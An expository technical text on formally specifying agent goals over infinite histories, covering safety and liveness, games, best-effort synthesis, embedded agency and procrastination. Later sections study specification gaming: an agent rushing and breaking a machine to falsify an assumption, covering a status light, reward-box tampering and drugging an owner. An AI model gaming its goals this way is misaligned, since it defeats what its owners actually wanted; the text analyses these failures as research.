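The classification changes if we consider only the histories that the environment allows. *Checking Properties within Fairness and Behavior Abstractions* uses the terms *relative safety* and *relative liveness* for the restricted versions. In the repair example, "eventually Done" is a liveness predicate but not a relative liveness predicate, because no allowed continuation of the prefix Waiting, rush, Broken reaches Done.

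### Splitting a predicate into safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider proved that every predicate is the conjunction of a safety predicate and a liveness predicate. Given a predicate G, define:

- S is true of a history if none of its prefixes refutes G.
- L is true of a history if the history satisfies G or has a prefix that refutes G.

The proof has three parts.

1. *S and L together are equivalent to G.* A history that satisfies G has no prefix that refutes G, so it satisfies both S and L. Conversely, if a history satisfies L and none of its prefixes refutes G, it must satisfy G.
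2. *S is a safety predicate.* If a history fails S, it has a prefix that refutes G. Every other history with that prefix fails S for the same reason.
3. *L is a liveness predicate.* Take any prefix. If some continuation satisfies G, that continuation satisfies L. If no continuation does, the prefix refutes G, and then every continuation satisfies L.

Now let G be "Done is eventually reached and Broken never is". A prefix refutes G exactly when it contains Broken, since a machine that has not broken could still reach Done and stay there. So S is "always not Broken". L is true if G is true or the machine breaks at some time, which simplifies to "the machine is eventually Done or Broken".

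The predicate "eventually Done" would also work as L, because the split is not unique. The construction produces the weakest liveness predicate that works.

The split is useful because the two parts need different kinds of proof. For a safety predicate, it is enough to show that nothing is wrong at the start and that no step makes anything go wrong. Always-careful passes this test for "always not Broken". For a liveness predicate, the usual method is to find a quantity that falls at each step and cannot fall forever, such as the number of repairs still to do. Always-careful has no such quantity, because any number of attempts can fail. It does reach Done with probability 1, but proving this takes an argument about probabilities.

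The split also helps people notice missing requirements. Manna and Pnueli describe a specification that forbids two programs from using a shared resource at once but does not require that any program ever gets to use it. A system in which no program ever uses the resource would satisfy this specification. Always-idle satisfies "always not Broken" in the same way.

Liveness on its own is a weaker notion than it looks. Alpern and Schneider also proved that if there are at least two states, every predicate is the conjunction of two *liveness* predicates. "Always not Broken", for example, is equivalent to the conjunction of these two:

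- The machine never breaks, or from some point on it is always Done.
- The machine never breaks, or from some point on it is always Waiting.

No prefix refutes either of them, since either ending can follow any prefix. But a history cannot have both endings, so the first break refutes the pair. A prefix can therefore refute a set of goals even if no prefix can refute any single goal in it. The construction requires infinite histories. If histories may also end, as in *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018), every liveness predicate must be true of every history that ends, so two liveness predicates can no longer exclude each other.

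### A distance between histories

These classes match standard notions from topology, the branch of mathematics that studies closeness and limits. Two histories are close if they agree for a long time. If they first differ at entry n, the distance between them is 2⁻ⁿ, where the starting state is entry 0, the first action is entry 1, and so on.

Suppose every careful attempt fails in one history, while attempt n succeeds in another. The two histories first differ at entry 2n, the state after that attempt, so the distance between them is 4⁻ⁿ. This is 1/64 for n = 3 and less than one millionth for n = 10. As n grows, the successful histories get arbitrarily close to the one in which every attempt fails, which is their *limit*.

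A set is *closed* if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. The set of histories that satisfy "eventually Done" is not closed, because the successful histories above belong to it and their limit does not. The set for "always not Broken" is closed, because if a limit contained Broken at some entry, the histories close enough to it would contain Broken at the same entry and so would not belong to the set. In general, a predicate is a safety predicate exactly when the set of histories that satisfy it is closed.

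A set of histories is *open* if, for each member, every history close enough to it is also in the set. Two histories are close when they share a long prefix, so a set is open exactly when each member has a finite prefix that is enough to confirm that it belongs to the set. Guarantee predicates therefore correspond exactly to open sets. A cylinder set consists of all histories with a given prefix, and every open set is a union of cylinder sets. Liveness predicates correspond to *dense* sets, which contain a member of every cylinder set.

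Recurrence predicates are one level up. "The agent idles infinitely often" means that it idles at least once, at least twice, and so on. Each of these conditions is open, since a prefix with i idle actions confirms "at least i times". The recurrence predicate is the intersection of all these conditions. As Amjad and colleagues point out, each condition can still be confirmed after any prefix, but no prefix confirms their intersection. In general, the recurrence predicates are the countable intersections of open sets, and their negations, the persistence predicates, are the countable unions of closed sets.

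### The deadline theorem

Some predicates are better suited to monitoring than others. For example, "The first action is careful, or the agent idles infinitely often" is settled at once if the agent starts with careful, but never if it starts with rush. The predicates best suited to monitoring are those settled by some prefix of *every* history. Amjad and colleagues prove that these are exactly the predicates that are both safety and guarantee predicates. If there are only finitely many states and actions, each such predicate is also settled within a fixed number of steps, which is the same for all histories.

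**Theorem.** Suppose there are finitely many states and actions. Suppose also that a program reads a history entry by entry and, for every history in H, eventually stops with the correct answer about G. Then there is a number N such that the first N entries of any history determine whether G holds for that history.

1. When the program stops, it has read only finitely many entries. It would give the same answer for any other history that begins with those entries, so they settle G.
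2. Call a finite beginning of a history *undecided* if the program has to read past it before answering. Any shorter beginning of an undecided one is also undecided.
3. Suppose that no N works. Then there are undecided beginnings of every length, so there are infinitely many of them.
4. There are finitely many possible starting states, so at least one of them begins infinitely many undecided beginnings. Choose it. There are finitely many actions, so at least one can come next and still leave infinitely many undecided beginnings. Choose that action, and continue in the same way forever.
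5. The choices make up a history in which every beginning is undecided. The program never stops on this history, which contradicts the assumption.

A program can also find N by testing all beginnings of length 1, then 2, and so on, until none is undecided. Conversely, a program can decide any predicate that depends only on the first N entries by using a finite table of answers. For example, "Done within 22 attempts" depends on the first 45 entries.

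No fixed number of steps N is enough to settle "eventually Done" on every history, because Done can always first occur at step N + 1. So no program can decide it on all histories. The same is true of "always not Broken".

Step 4 depends on finiteness. If the agent's first action could be to name any whole number n, a program could always decide "the machine is Done n steps later", but no single deadline would work for every n. In topology, the property used in this step is called *compactness*. *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* (2025) gives a sufficient condition for it: the set is closed and has only finitely many prefixes of each length.

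Step 1 is a case of a general fact, that every computable function is continuous. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, use both facts for functions that assign a real number to each history. For these, "computable" means that a program can approximate the number as closely as one likes. For every error ε > 0, one can then compute a horizon such that histories that agree up to the horizon have values within ε of each other. (They use this to show that agents can learn to pursue such objectives from a limited amount of experience.)

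A discounted sum is computable in this sense even though it depends on every step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, two histories that agree for the first 66 steps have sums within 0.01 of each other. If a predicate is computable in this sense, its horizon for ε = ½ is a strict deadline, because its only values are 0 and 1, and two such values within ½ of each other are equal.

The theorem concerns programs that must judge a history from its entries. It does not rule out calculating a success *probability* from a policy and an environment model, which for always-careful required solving only one equation.

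### Is an undecidable goal legitimate?

Some decision theorists would still reject "eventually Done" as a goal, on the grounds that an agent's utility function should be computable. Abram Demski argues against them in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020). Demski's target, "reductive utility", combines three claims:

- An agent's beliefs are about complete descriptions of the physical world.
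- Its utility function assigns a number to each complete description.
- This function is computable.

The third claim excludes some preferences that seem reasonable. In Demski's example, pressing a button is worth 10 no matter when the agent does it, and never pressing it is worth −10. A program that looks for the press would search forever in a world where the agent never presses the button. The example comes from the procrastination paradox, in which an agent can always put off the press for one more day. Demski considers the preference legitimate and therefore gives up reductive utility, though one could also count the exclusion in favour of reductive utility, since it removes the paradox.

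The replacement comes from the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker. It assigns utilities to propositions, and there need not be any complete worlds at all. The utilities must fit together. If A and B cannot both be true, then

U(A or B) = (P(A) · U(A) + P(B) · U(B)) / (P(A) + P(B)),

where P(A) is the agent's probability for A. Suppose an agent assigns utility 1 to "the machine is eventually repaired" and 0 to "it never is". It thinks the repair will happen at step 1 with probability ¼, at step 2 with probability ⅛, and so on, which leaves a probability of ½ that it never happens. The agent's expected utility is ½ at the start. It falls to ⅓ after one step without a repair, then to ⅕ and 1/9. Each update is an easy calculation, and the agent never has to evaluate a complete history.

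Vanessa Kosoy, whose definition of goal-directed intelligence the previous section covered, reviewed the essay and was not persuaded. She agrees that defining utility on complete physical descriptions is a real problem, since an agent would have to redefine its goals whenever its understanding of physics improved. But she thinks the Jeffrey-Bolker framework is only a hint of a solution, because it does not specify the language of the propositions or how the agent updates. She also doubts that we need uncomputable utilities, when the theory of agents with computable ones is still far from complete.

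Her strongest objection is a counterexample to the claim that the updates are easy. Suppose we pick a computer program at random, and the button is pressed at step n exactly when the program halts after n steps. This process is easy to simulate, but the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program halts. No program can compute that number, known as Chaitin's constant, to arbitrary precision. So moving from histories to propositions does not always make expected utility computable.

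Demski hopes that *logical induction* will help here. This method assigns probabilities to mathematical statements so that no efficient betting strategy can exploit those probabilities without limit. But Demski grants that it does not guarantee correct beliefs about questions such as whether a program halts.

Kosoy's counterexample refutes the general claim, but it depends on an environment that can run arbitrary programs. In a known environment with finitely many states, like the repair example, a program can calculate the exact success probability of any LTL formula. "Eventually Done" is still undecidable on histories in such an environment, but this causes no difficulty in choosing a policy. The counterexample fully applies to agents that have to consider every computable environment.

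The opposite side also has a formal argument, in Lopez-Wild's *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*. It starts from the view that humans, animals and algorithms are most likely all computable agents. The classical von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem holds that an agent whose preferences over lotteries satisfy certain axioms acts as if it maximised an expected utility. Lopez-Wild proves that the utility function is computable if the preferences are also "computable continuous", which roughly means that small changes to a lottery do not reverse a strict preference, and that a program can list everything better or worse than a given simple lottery.

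An agent that maximises the probability of "eventually Done" fails this continuity condition. It is indifferent between a guaranteed repair at attempt 10 and a guaranteed repair at attempt 1,000,000. It strictly prefers both to endless waiting, even though delaying the repair further and further gets arbitrarily close to it. Anyone who considers this preference reasonable will reject continuity, so the theorem helps locate the disagreement but does not settle it.

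### What LTL and finite automata cannot express

LTL can express all the repair goals so far, but not every simple pattern. No LTL formula is equivalent to "the agent is careful at every even-numbered step", with the other steps unrestricted. A finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of memory states, can recognise this pattern by switching between two states. A predicate is *omega-regular* if such an automaton can recognise it by reading the infinite history. Every LTL formula defines an omega-regular predicate, and Manna and Pnueli describe the automata that correspond to temporal logic as "non-counting".

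Omega-regular predicates do not allow unbounded counting. For example, "at no time has the agent rushed more often than it has been careful" is a safety predicate, and a program with a counter can detect any violation, but no finite automaton can check it correctly. Because the automaton has finitely many states, for some i < j it is in the same state after i careful actions as after j. If the agent then rushes j times and idles forever, the predicate fails in the first case and holds in the second, but the automaton gives the same answer for both.

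There is also a topological reason why some predicates are not omega-regular. Every omega-regular predicate combines finitely many recurrence and persistence predicates using "and", "or" and "not". "The pauses between inspections grow without limit" means that for every length k, pauses of length k or less occur only finitely often. This is an infinite list of persistence predicates that must all hold, and no finite combination of recurrence and persistence predicates is equivalent to it.

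Other conditions compare several histories, so they are not predicates on histories. An example is "the agent's first action is the same in every history". A policy that starts with careful and then idles forever meets this condition, and so does one that starts with rush and then idles forever. An agent that tosses a coin once to choose between these policies violates it. But either policy could have produced each history that the agent produces when following it, so a predicate true of all the policies' histories is also true of all the agent's histories. Computer scientists call such conditions *hyperproperties*. A typical example from computer security is that a program's public output must not depend on a secret input, which can be checked only by comparing runs with different secrets.

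## How the environment model decides what counts as success

The predicate "eventually Done" is true of the same histories in every workshop, but what an agent has to do to satisfy it depends on the environment model. Suppose first that rush always works. The model is then *deterministic*, meaning that each action in a given state can lead to only one next state. A fixed sequence of actions produces exactly one history, so the agent only has to find a sequence whose history satisfies the predicate. Here the single action "rush" is enough.

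In a *nondeterministic* model, the agent knows which next states are possible but not how likely they are. The repair example becomes nondeterministic if we keep its possible transitions and drop their probabilities. Under the strictest standard, a policy succeeds only if every history it allows satisfies the predicate. *Concurrent Reachability Games* asks whether the system can get from one state to another no matter what the environment does. No policy meets this standard for reaching Done, because a rush may break the machine and careful attempts may fail forever. Always-careful and always-idle both meet it for "always not Broken".

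Adding probabilities makes weaker standards available. A policy can then succeed almost surely, with probability 1, without succeeding *surely*, on every possible history. If neither is available, the agent can aim for the greatest success probability there is. (Sometimes there is no greatest one, a problem for the next section.)

Baral and Zhao, in *Goal specification in presence of non-deterministic actions*, distinguish further meanings of "achieve p" that do not need probabilities. The agent may have to reach p on every history that its policy allows, or on at least one, or it may have to keep p possible at every step. The last of these is a condition on a policy, since it depends on what else could have happened. For "eventually Done" the standards compare as follows:

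| Policy | Some history succeeds | Success is possible at every step | Success probability | Every history succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always-rush | yes | no | 0.8 | no |
| always-careful | yes | yes | 1 | no |
| always-idle | no | no | 0 | no |

Planning researchers use the term *strong-cyclic* for trial-and-error policies like always-careful, which keep the goal reachable until they reach it. In a Markovian environment, such policies reach the goal with probability 1, as Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues note in *Beyond strong-cyclic*. This does not depend on the exact probabilities, so always-careful would still reach Done with probability 1 if each careful attempt had a 0.001 chance of success instead of 0.1.

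The Markov condition does matter. Suppose that every failed attempt wears the machine, so that attempt n succeeds with probability 1/(n + 1)². Each attempt still has a chance, but the probability that all of them fail is

(1 − 1/4) · (1 − 1/9) · (1 − 1/16) · … = 1/2.

Always-careful now reaches Done with probability only 0.5, and always-rush, at 0.8, is the better policy of the two.

The exact probabilities can also matter when the predicate involves unbounded counting. In *Stochastic Best-Effort Strategies for Borel Goals*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues give the example of a system that, at each step, moves left with probability p and right otherwise. The predicate is "at some time it has moved left more often than right". Its probability is 1 if p is at least ½ but only 2/3 if p = 0.4, although the same moves are possible in both cases.

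### Games on infinite histories

Sure success in a nondeterministic model means winning a game in which the agent picks an action, an opponent picks one of the possible next states, and this continues forever. The agent wins if the history satisfies the predicate. The opponent's strategy gives a next state for every prefix and action.

A game is *determined* if one of the two players has a winning strategy. Even if every policy loses to some strategy of the opponent, the opponent might not have a winning strategy, because different policies could lose to different strategies, with no single strategy that defeats them all. In the repair example, the opponent can defeat every policy with one strategy, which answers careful with Waiting and rush with Broken.

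David Gale and Frank Stewart proved in 1953 that the game is determined for every guarantee predicate and every safety predicate.

1. Suppose that the agent has no winning policy at the start.
2. Then for each action, the opponent has a response after which the agent still has no winning policy. Otherwise the agent could take an action after which it could win against every response, and so it would have had a winning policy.
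3. Let the opponent always choose such a response. The agent then has no winning policy after any prefix.
4. If the history satisfied G, some prefix would confirm G, and from that prefix on every policy would win. This contradicts step 3, so the history does not satisfy G and the opponent wins.

The same argument works for a safety predicate with the players' roles exchanged, because the opponent wins as soon as a prefix refutes the predicate.

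In 1975 Donald Martin extended the result to all *Borel* sets, the sets built from cylinder sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. These include every omega-regular predicate and therefore every LTL formula. So for any LTL goal in a nondeterministic model, either some policy guarantees the goal or some strategy of the environment prevents it.

Beyond Borel sets this can fail. Gale and Stewart used the axiom of choice to construct a game in which neither player has a winning strategy. We assume that both players always have at least two options, and we list all strategies of both players so that fewer strategies come before any given one than there are histories. Going through the list, we choose for each strategy a history that it allows and that we haven't already chosen. This is always possible because each strategy allows as many histories as there are altogether.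 We make the predicate false on the history chosen for each of the agent's policies and true on the history chosen for each of the opponent's strategies, so every strategy on either side can lose.

Nobody can write such a predicate down explicitly. But the *analytic* sets are a natural class just beyond the Borel sets, and the standard axioms of set theory do not settle whether all analytic games are determined. Martin proved in 1970 that they are if there exists a measurable cardinal, a kind of very large infinite number.

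It also matters whether the agent and the environment take turns or move at the same time. Suppose a machine has one of two faults, and the environment picks the fault at the same moment as the agent picks a tool. The wrong tool breaks the machine. Neither side has a choice that guarantees a win, but if either tosses a coin to choose, the agent succeeds with probability exactly ½. This is the *value* of the game, the highest success probability that the agent can guarantee, or come arbitrarily close to guaranteeing, and also the lowest to which the environment can hold it. *Strategy Complexity of Büchi Objectives in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2024) describes as a central result that such a value exists for every Borel objective when both players have finitely many actions. Martin proved this in 1998, as did Ashok Maitra and William Sudderth.

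### Best-effort strategies

In the nondeterministic repair example, every policy loses to some opponent, so an agent that looks only for a winning policy has no reason to try the repair rather than idle. But nothing in the workshop is working against the agent, and a policy that might succeed seems better than one that cannot.

*Best-Effort Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2021) makes this precise by borrowing dominance from game theory. One policy *dominates* another if it achieves the goal for every permitted environment strategy for which the other does. It *strictly* dominates the other if it also achieves the goal for at least one more. A policy is *best-effort* if no policy strictly dominates it.

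Every LTL goal has a best-effort policy. If some policy guarantees the goal, the best-effort policies are exactly the ones that guarantee it. In the worst case, finding a best-effort policy is no harder than deciding whether any policy guarantees the goal, hence the paper's subtitle, "Doing Your Best Is Not Harder Than Giving Up".

Always-idle never reaches Done, whereas always-careful reaches it if the environment ever lets a careful attempt succeed. So always-careful strictly dominates always-idle. Always-careful and always-rush are harder to compare:

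- If the environment answers rush with Done and careful always with Waiting, only always-rush succeeds.
- If the environment answers rush with Broken and careful with Done, only always-careful succeeds.

*Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) distinguishes best-effort strategies from *dominant* ones, which dominate every other strategy. A best-effort strategy always exists, but a dominant one may not, and none exists for "eventually Done".

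Best-effort policies can also be recognised one prefix at a time. A policy's value after a prefix is "winning" if it achieves the goal against every permitted environment strategy that fits the prefix, "losing" if it achieves the goal against none of them, and "pending" otherwise. A policy is best-effort exactly when, after every prefix that can arise under it, its value is the best that any policy could have there. While the machine is Waiting, no policy is winning, so the best value is pending, which always-careful and always-rush both have. Once the machine is Broken, every policy is losing, so losing there doesn't stop always-rush from being best-effort.

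The strategy "careful ten times, then idle forever" is not best-effort by this test, because it stops trying while success is still possible. The test does allow procrastination, so "idle a million times, then rush" is best-effort. Rushing at once does not dominate it, because an environment strategy may respond to a rush with Broken today and with Done a million steps later.

The best-effort definition does better on an example that Baral and Zhao use to show how hard it is to express "try your best to reach p". The agent's first action takes it to one of two places. From the first, one action is guaranteed to reach p, another may reach p or lead to a dead end, and a third may reach p or leave the agent where it is. From the second, the best action may reach p or lead to a dead end. Baral and Zhao consider seven policies and prefer the one that takes the guaranteed action from the first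 place and the best available action from the second. Their formula "wherever p is still possible, the policy may reach it" accepts this policy, but it also accepts two policies that don't take the guaranteed action. Only the preferred policy is best-effort, because each of the others is pending or losing after some prefix where it could have done better.

### Ranking careful against rush

One way to rank always-careful against always-rush is to assume that the environment lets careful attempts on a waiting machine fail only finitely many times. Always-careful then guarantees Done, so every best-effort policy must guarantee it too. Always-rush does not guarantee Done, because a rush can still break the machine. This assumption replaces the probability 0.1 in the original model with a condition that needs no number.

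The paper on Borel goals studies an intermediate case, in which the agent knows that the environment is random and which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. The probabilities may also depend on the whole prefix. One policy now dominates another if its success probability is at least as high in every such environment. Aminof and colleagues prove that best-effort policies in this sense exist for every Borel goal. They are the policies that do both of the following after every prefix that can arise:

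- They succeed with probability 1 in every permitted environment, if any policy can do so.
- They have a positive chance of success in at least one permitted environment, if any policy can have one.

Another permitted environment can raise any positive chance almost to 1. In one workshop, a rush can succeed with probability 0.999, while careful attempts wear the machine and reach Done with probability 0.5, so always-careful still does not dominate always-rush. Always-careful does strictly dominate always-rush if each environment has some positive lower limit on the probabilities of its possible transitions. The chance of a careful repair then cannot shrink towards 0, so always-careful reaches Done with probability 1 in every permitted environment, while always-rush does so in none.

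According to *Beyond Strong-Cyclic*, a best-effort policy with finite memory for an LTL goal stays best-effort when the probabilities change, as long as the same transitions remain possible, so exact probabilities aren't needed. But the standard also ignores differences that matter in practice. If one kind of rush succeeded with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and no safer action existed, both would be best-effort.

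*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, a survey by Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), contrasts best-effort strategies with *robust* ones. Robust strategies satisfy the requirements as well as possible in the worst case, while best-effort strategies improve the chance of satisfying all of them when the environment is friendly. An owner who must avoid a broken machine would want a robust strategy.

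### When the environment contains other agents

Much of an agent's environment may consist of other agents with their own goals. *Specifying Agent Strategy Spaces via LTL Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) describes such systems from the point of view of a manager who cannot see inside the agents. The manager gives each agent an LTL goal and a set of assumptions about the others' strategies. For example, a mechanic may have to guarantee "eventually Done" if the supplier delivers every order, and the supplier may have to deliver if the mechanic pays every bill. Assumptions can be nested to any depth, and two agents can hold contradictory assumptions about a third.

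Without knowing which permitted strategy each agent has chosen, the manager can use the specifications to calculate every history that the permitted strategies could produce and check whether the whole system satisfies a further LTL formula. The manager can also build a finite automaton that reads the prefix so far and reports the first move by which an agent breaks its specification. This *guardrail* cannot detect an agent that has to order a part eventually and never does, because after any prefix the agent could still order it later.

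The paper covers strategies that guarantee their goals, not best-effort ones. It shows that if no strategy satisfies the assumption about some other agent, every policy counts as a success, because a policy only has to succeed against strategies that satisfy the assumption.

Circular definitions make this worse. Suppose two agents each rely on the other's specification and neither can guarantee its goal alone. If the calculation starts by permitting every strategy, neither agent can guarantee its goal, so both sets of successful strategies are empty. Every strategy succeeds against an empty set, so the next round permits them all again, and the calculation alternates forever. The paper therefore excludes definitions that refer to themselves. Where a stable pair of sets exists, it resembles a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. There may be several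 such pairs, with no way for the agents to agree on one.

### Succeeding by making the assumption false

Owners often state a task together with an assumption, as in "if the environment behaves, achieve the goal". The obvious predicate for this is an implication, which is true of every history in which the assumption fails, so an agent can satisfy it by making the assumption fail.

Suppose the machine's owner expects it not to break and writes the goal as "if the machine never breaks, it is eventually Done". Always-rush satisfies this surely, because either the rush works or it breaks the machine, which makes the assumption false and the implication true. Always-careful satisfies it only almost surely, since its attempts could all fail. An agent that requires sure success will therefore rush and break the machine one time in five. An agent that maximises the success probability is indifferent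 between the two policies. Replacing the implication with a conditional probability does not help, because always-rush reaches Done with probability 1 given that the machine never breaks.

This also happens in practice. Rupak Majumdar, Nir Piterman and Anne-Kathrin Schmuck reported in 2019 that tools for *reactive synthesis*, which automatically builds programs from temporal-logic specifications, often produce strategies that prevent the environment from meeting the assumptions made about it.

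*Best-Effort Synthesis* instead treats an assumption as the set of environment strategies that keep the assumption true whatever the agent does, so the agent cannot falsify it. When the aim is guaranteed success, the problems of finding a policy under this reading and under the implication reduce to each other. For best-effort policies, the two readings can give different results, as Aminof and colleagues show with an example from *Star Wars*.

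The droid C-3PO has to load boxes onto a ship and can lift 30 kilograms per step. Its captors will dismantle it if it stops while boxes are waiting, or if boxes remain when the ship has to leave. If it sees Luke Skywalker, it will be rescued two steps later. C-3PO's goal is to avoid being dismantled until the rescue, which it cannot guarantee. Under these rules, its best effort is to keep loading. The rules could instead be written into the goal as an implication, so that C-3PO succeeds if it reaches its original goal or if the captors break the rules. Some captors might start with 40 kilograms of boxes, break the rules by sparing C-3PO if it loads nothing, and send the ship away and dismantle it if it loads something. Against these captors, idling satisfies the implication and loading does not. So no policy that starts by loading dominates one that starts by idling, and some best-effort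 policies for the implication load nothing at first, which is certain to get C-3PO dismantled under the actual rules.

The reply works for assumptions that the environment can keep whatever the agent does, and that it actually does keep. It does not help the machine's owner, because the actual workshop is not one of the environment strategies that never break the machine. Those strategies all respond to rush with Done, so always-rush still wins under the owner's assumption. The owner should have assumed only that the machine does not break *unless the agent rushes*. Under that assumption, rushing no longer guarantees success.

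Majumdar and colleagues propose also requiring the agent to always leave the environment able to meet its liveness assumptions. A similar requirement for "the machine never breaks" would rule out rushing, since nothing can restore the assumption once the machine is Broken. When the agent has this much influence over an assumption, it is simpler to make the assumption part of the goal. If the goal is "eventually Done and always not Broken", always-rush fails whenever the machine breaks.

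### Goals on states and goals on observations

Suppose the agent no longer sees the machine's state directly, but only a light that turns green when the machine is Done. Suppose also that a fourth action, "cover", puts a green filter over the light. If the predicate is "the agent sees green within three steps", cover satisfies it with probability 1 while leaving the machine unrepaired. Always-rush satisfies it with probability 0.8, and always-careful with probability 0.271.

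Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a general version of this in 2011, a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. They argued that a reward-maximising agent would use it. Bill Hibbard replied in 2012 that an agent should first infer a model of the environment from its interactions, and then calculate utility from the states of that model. If such an agent wants the machine to be Done and knows what the filter does, it calculates that covering the light leaves the machine in Waiting, so the filter would remove useful information without making success more likely.

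*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses a related proposal by Daniel Dewey. An agent told to get high output from a box that issues rewards has a reason to tamper with the box. If the agent instead uses the current box to score the expected outcomes of its plans, the plan to tamper gets a low score. Demski and Garrabrant find it striking that this change removes a problem that had survived many other fixes. But someone still has to specify what the box computes. If the predicate is "the owner is satisfied", an agent might give the owner a drug that makes satisfaction easy, and this would count as real success because the predicate would be true of the modelled state.

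Hibbard's reply also depends on the inferred model. A goal on states removes the agent's motive to deceive itself, but the agent can still be deceived. Suppose that before looking at the light, an agent thinks that the machine is Done with probability 0.5 and, independently, that someone has already fitted a filter that makes the light look green with probability 0.1. If the agent then sees a green light, the probability that the machine is Done becomes 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 · 0.1), or about 0.91, and looking again will not change it.

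A goal on observations is not necessarily a mistake. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* gives examples of agents that care about observations, such as a person who would choose to enter a perfect virtual reality. Behaviour rarely shows which kind of goal an agent has, since someone who refuses to enter might care about the world or might only dislike the observation of entering. Whether covering the light is a failure therefore depends on what the designer wanted.

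### An agent inside its environment

The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) takes the agent's action as an input from outside. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with Alexei, who plays a video game through a screen and a controller. The game is a function from button presses to pictures, and Alexei looks for the best input. Their other character, Emmy, is part of the world she wants to change. Her action is one more fact about that world, and only one of her possible actions ever happens.

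An agent like Emmy may be able to predict its own action. If it is certain that it will not rush, then the probability of Done *given* that it rushes is 0/0, which is undefined. An agent that reasons by logical proof has a stranger problem, called the *five-and-ten problem*. The agent can take either $5 or $10. It knows its own program, which searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. Given enough time to search, this agent takes the 5.

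1. Let S be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".
2. Suppose that S has a proof. The agent will find it and take the 5.
3. Then the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because a conditional with a false condition counts as true in logic. So S is true.
4. The agent can prove all this, so it can prove that *if* S has a proof, S is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, whenever one can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, one can prove the statement itself. So S has a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the 5.

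The difficulty is in the environment model, which is one half of the goal. The predicate "the agent gets 10 dollars" is clear, but the agent's model is useless for predicting what would happen if it acted differently.

One reply is to compute the policy outside the agent. An engineer who computes a policy for a repair robot can treat the robot's actions as free inputs, because the engineer is not the robot. Most applied planning works this way. The approach fails when the environment contains copies of the agent, or people who can predict it, because they respond to the agent's whole policy and not only to the action it takes.

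In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability that it is high. The higher his probability, the more Alice loses, up to 1 dollar if he is certain. If her card is low, showing it costs her nothing, while hiding it costs 25 cents. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so her expected loss is 50 cents. If she never shows a card, her expected loss is 25 cents. The consequences of hiding a high card depend on what she would have done with a low one.

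A predicate goal can accommodate this if the model assigns probabilities to histories for each complete policy, instead of deriving them from P(s′ | s, a). The success probability is then still defined, and Alice can choose the policy most likely to succeed. *Updateless decision theory* recommends this kind of choice, in which an agent follows the policy that would have seemed wisest in advance. Demski and Garrabrant object that a real agent's earlier self cannot foresee every situation. An agent smaller than its world cannot hold an exact model of that world, so the true environment may not be among the possibilities it considers. They leave open how such an agent should reason about actions it will not take.

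*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* accepts that the boundary between agent and environment is not real, but treats an agent's discovery of this as less of a problem. People once thought of themselves as separate from the physical world, and they could still act after learning that they were made of atoms. This suggests that an imperfect boundary can be good enough to act on, though it doesn't show that an agent's goal stays the same if the agent moves the boundary.

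### When the model's vocabulary changes

Histories are made of the model's states and actions, so if the agent replaces its model with a better one that has different states, the old predicate doesn't apply to the new histories. In an example from *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, Alice has a utility function over three-dimensional states of the world and discovers that the world has four dimensions. Strictly, her function is undefined for four-dimensional states, though she might add up the utilities of all the three-dimensional slices and conclude that her utility is infinite.

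The same problem can arise in the repair example. Suppose the agent learns that some repaired machines have a hidden crack and will fail within a year. Its new model replaces Done with two states, "repaired and sound" and "repaired but cracked". Should "repaired but cracked" count as Done?

Peter de Blanc, who called such events *ontological crises*, proposed in 2011 that the agent should translate the new states into the old ones in the way that best preserves how the states lead to one another. Done was permanent in the old model, but a cracked machine does not stay repaired, so this method counts against translating "repaired but cracked" as Done. That seems right for an owner who needs the machine for ten years, but not for one who needs it only this afternoon, and the structure of the old model does not include how long the owner needs it.

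Another reply is to make the goal conditional on the model from the start. Alice values three-dimensional states given that the world has three dimensions, and switches to another utility function if she learns otherwise. This avoids applying a utility function where it has no meaning, but someone still has to supply the other function.

Demski and Garrabrant point out that people mostly value things that exist only in high-level descriptions, such as tables and chairs. A change in fundamental physics leaves these descriptions largely unchanged, so a predicate about repaired machines can still apply after the discovery that machines are made of quarks. This is a good reason to state predicates in everyday terms, but it helps less with the crack, which changes the everyday description itself. Demski and Garrabrant say they would also like an account of what happens to values when high-level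 descriptions change radically.

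## Goals without a deadline

"Eventually Done" sets no deadline, so no finite delay makes the goal fail. A best-effort policy may therefore idle a million times before it tries to repair the machine. Delaying forever does make the goal fail, but an agent that judges its choices one step at a time can fail to distinguish a finite delay from an endless one. This is the *procrastination paradox*, the source of Demski's button example.

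### The paradox and a variant

Suppose an agent has a button that always works. At each step it can press or wait, and its goal is "the agent presses the button at some time". However many steps it has waited, it can still succeed with probability 1 by pressing at the next one. An agent that only avoids lowering its chance of success may therefore wait forever and never achieve its goal.

There is nothing wrong with the goal itself. The agent achieves it whether it presses now or at step 1,000. Infinitely many policies are best, but the agent's rule does not make it follow any of them.

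In a variant of the paradox, pressing later is worth more: a press at step t is worth 1 − 2⁻ᵗ, and never pressing is worth 0. Waiting one more step always improves on pressing, so for every policy that is sure to press there is a better one, and no policy is best. Breaking ties in favour of pressing solves the original problem but not this one, because here there are no ties. Chance can produce the same effect. An agent holds 1 unit and may toss a fair coin as often as it likes. Heads triples its holdings and tails reduces them to zero. Each toss raises the expected amount by 50%, but an agent that always tosses ends up with nothing, with probability 1.

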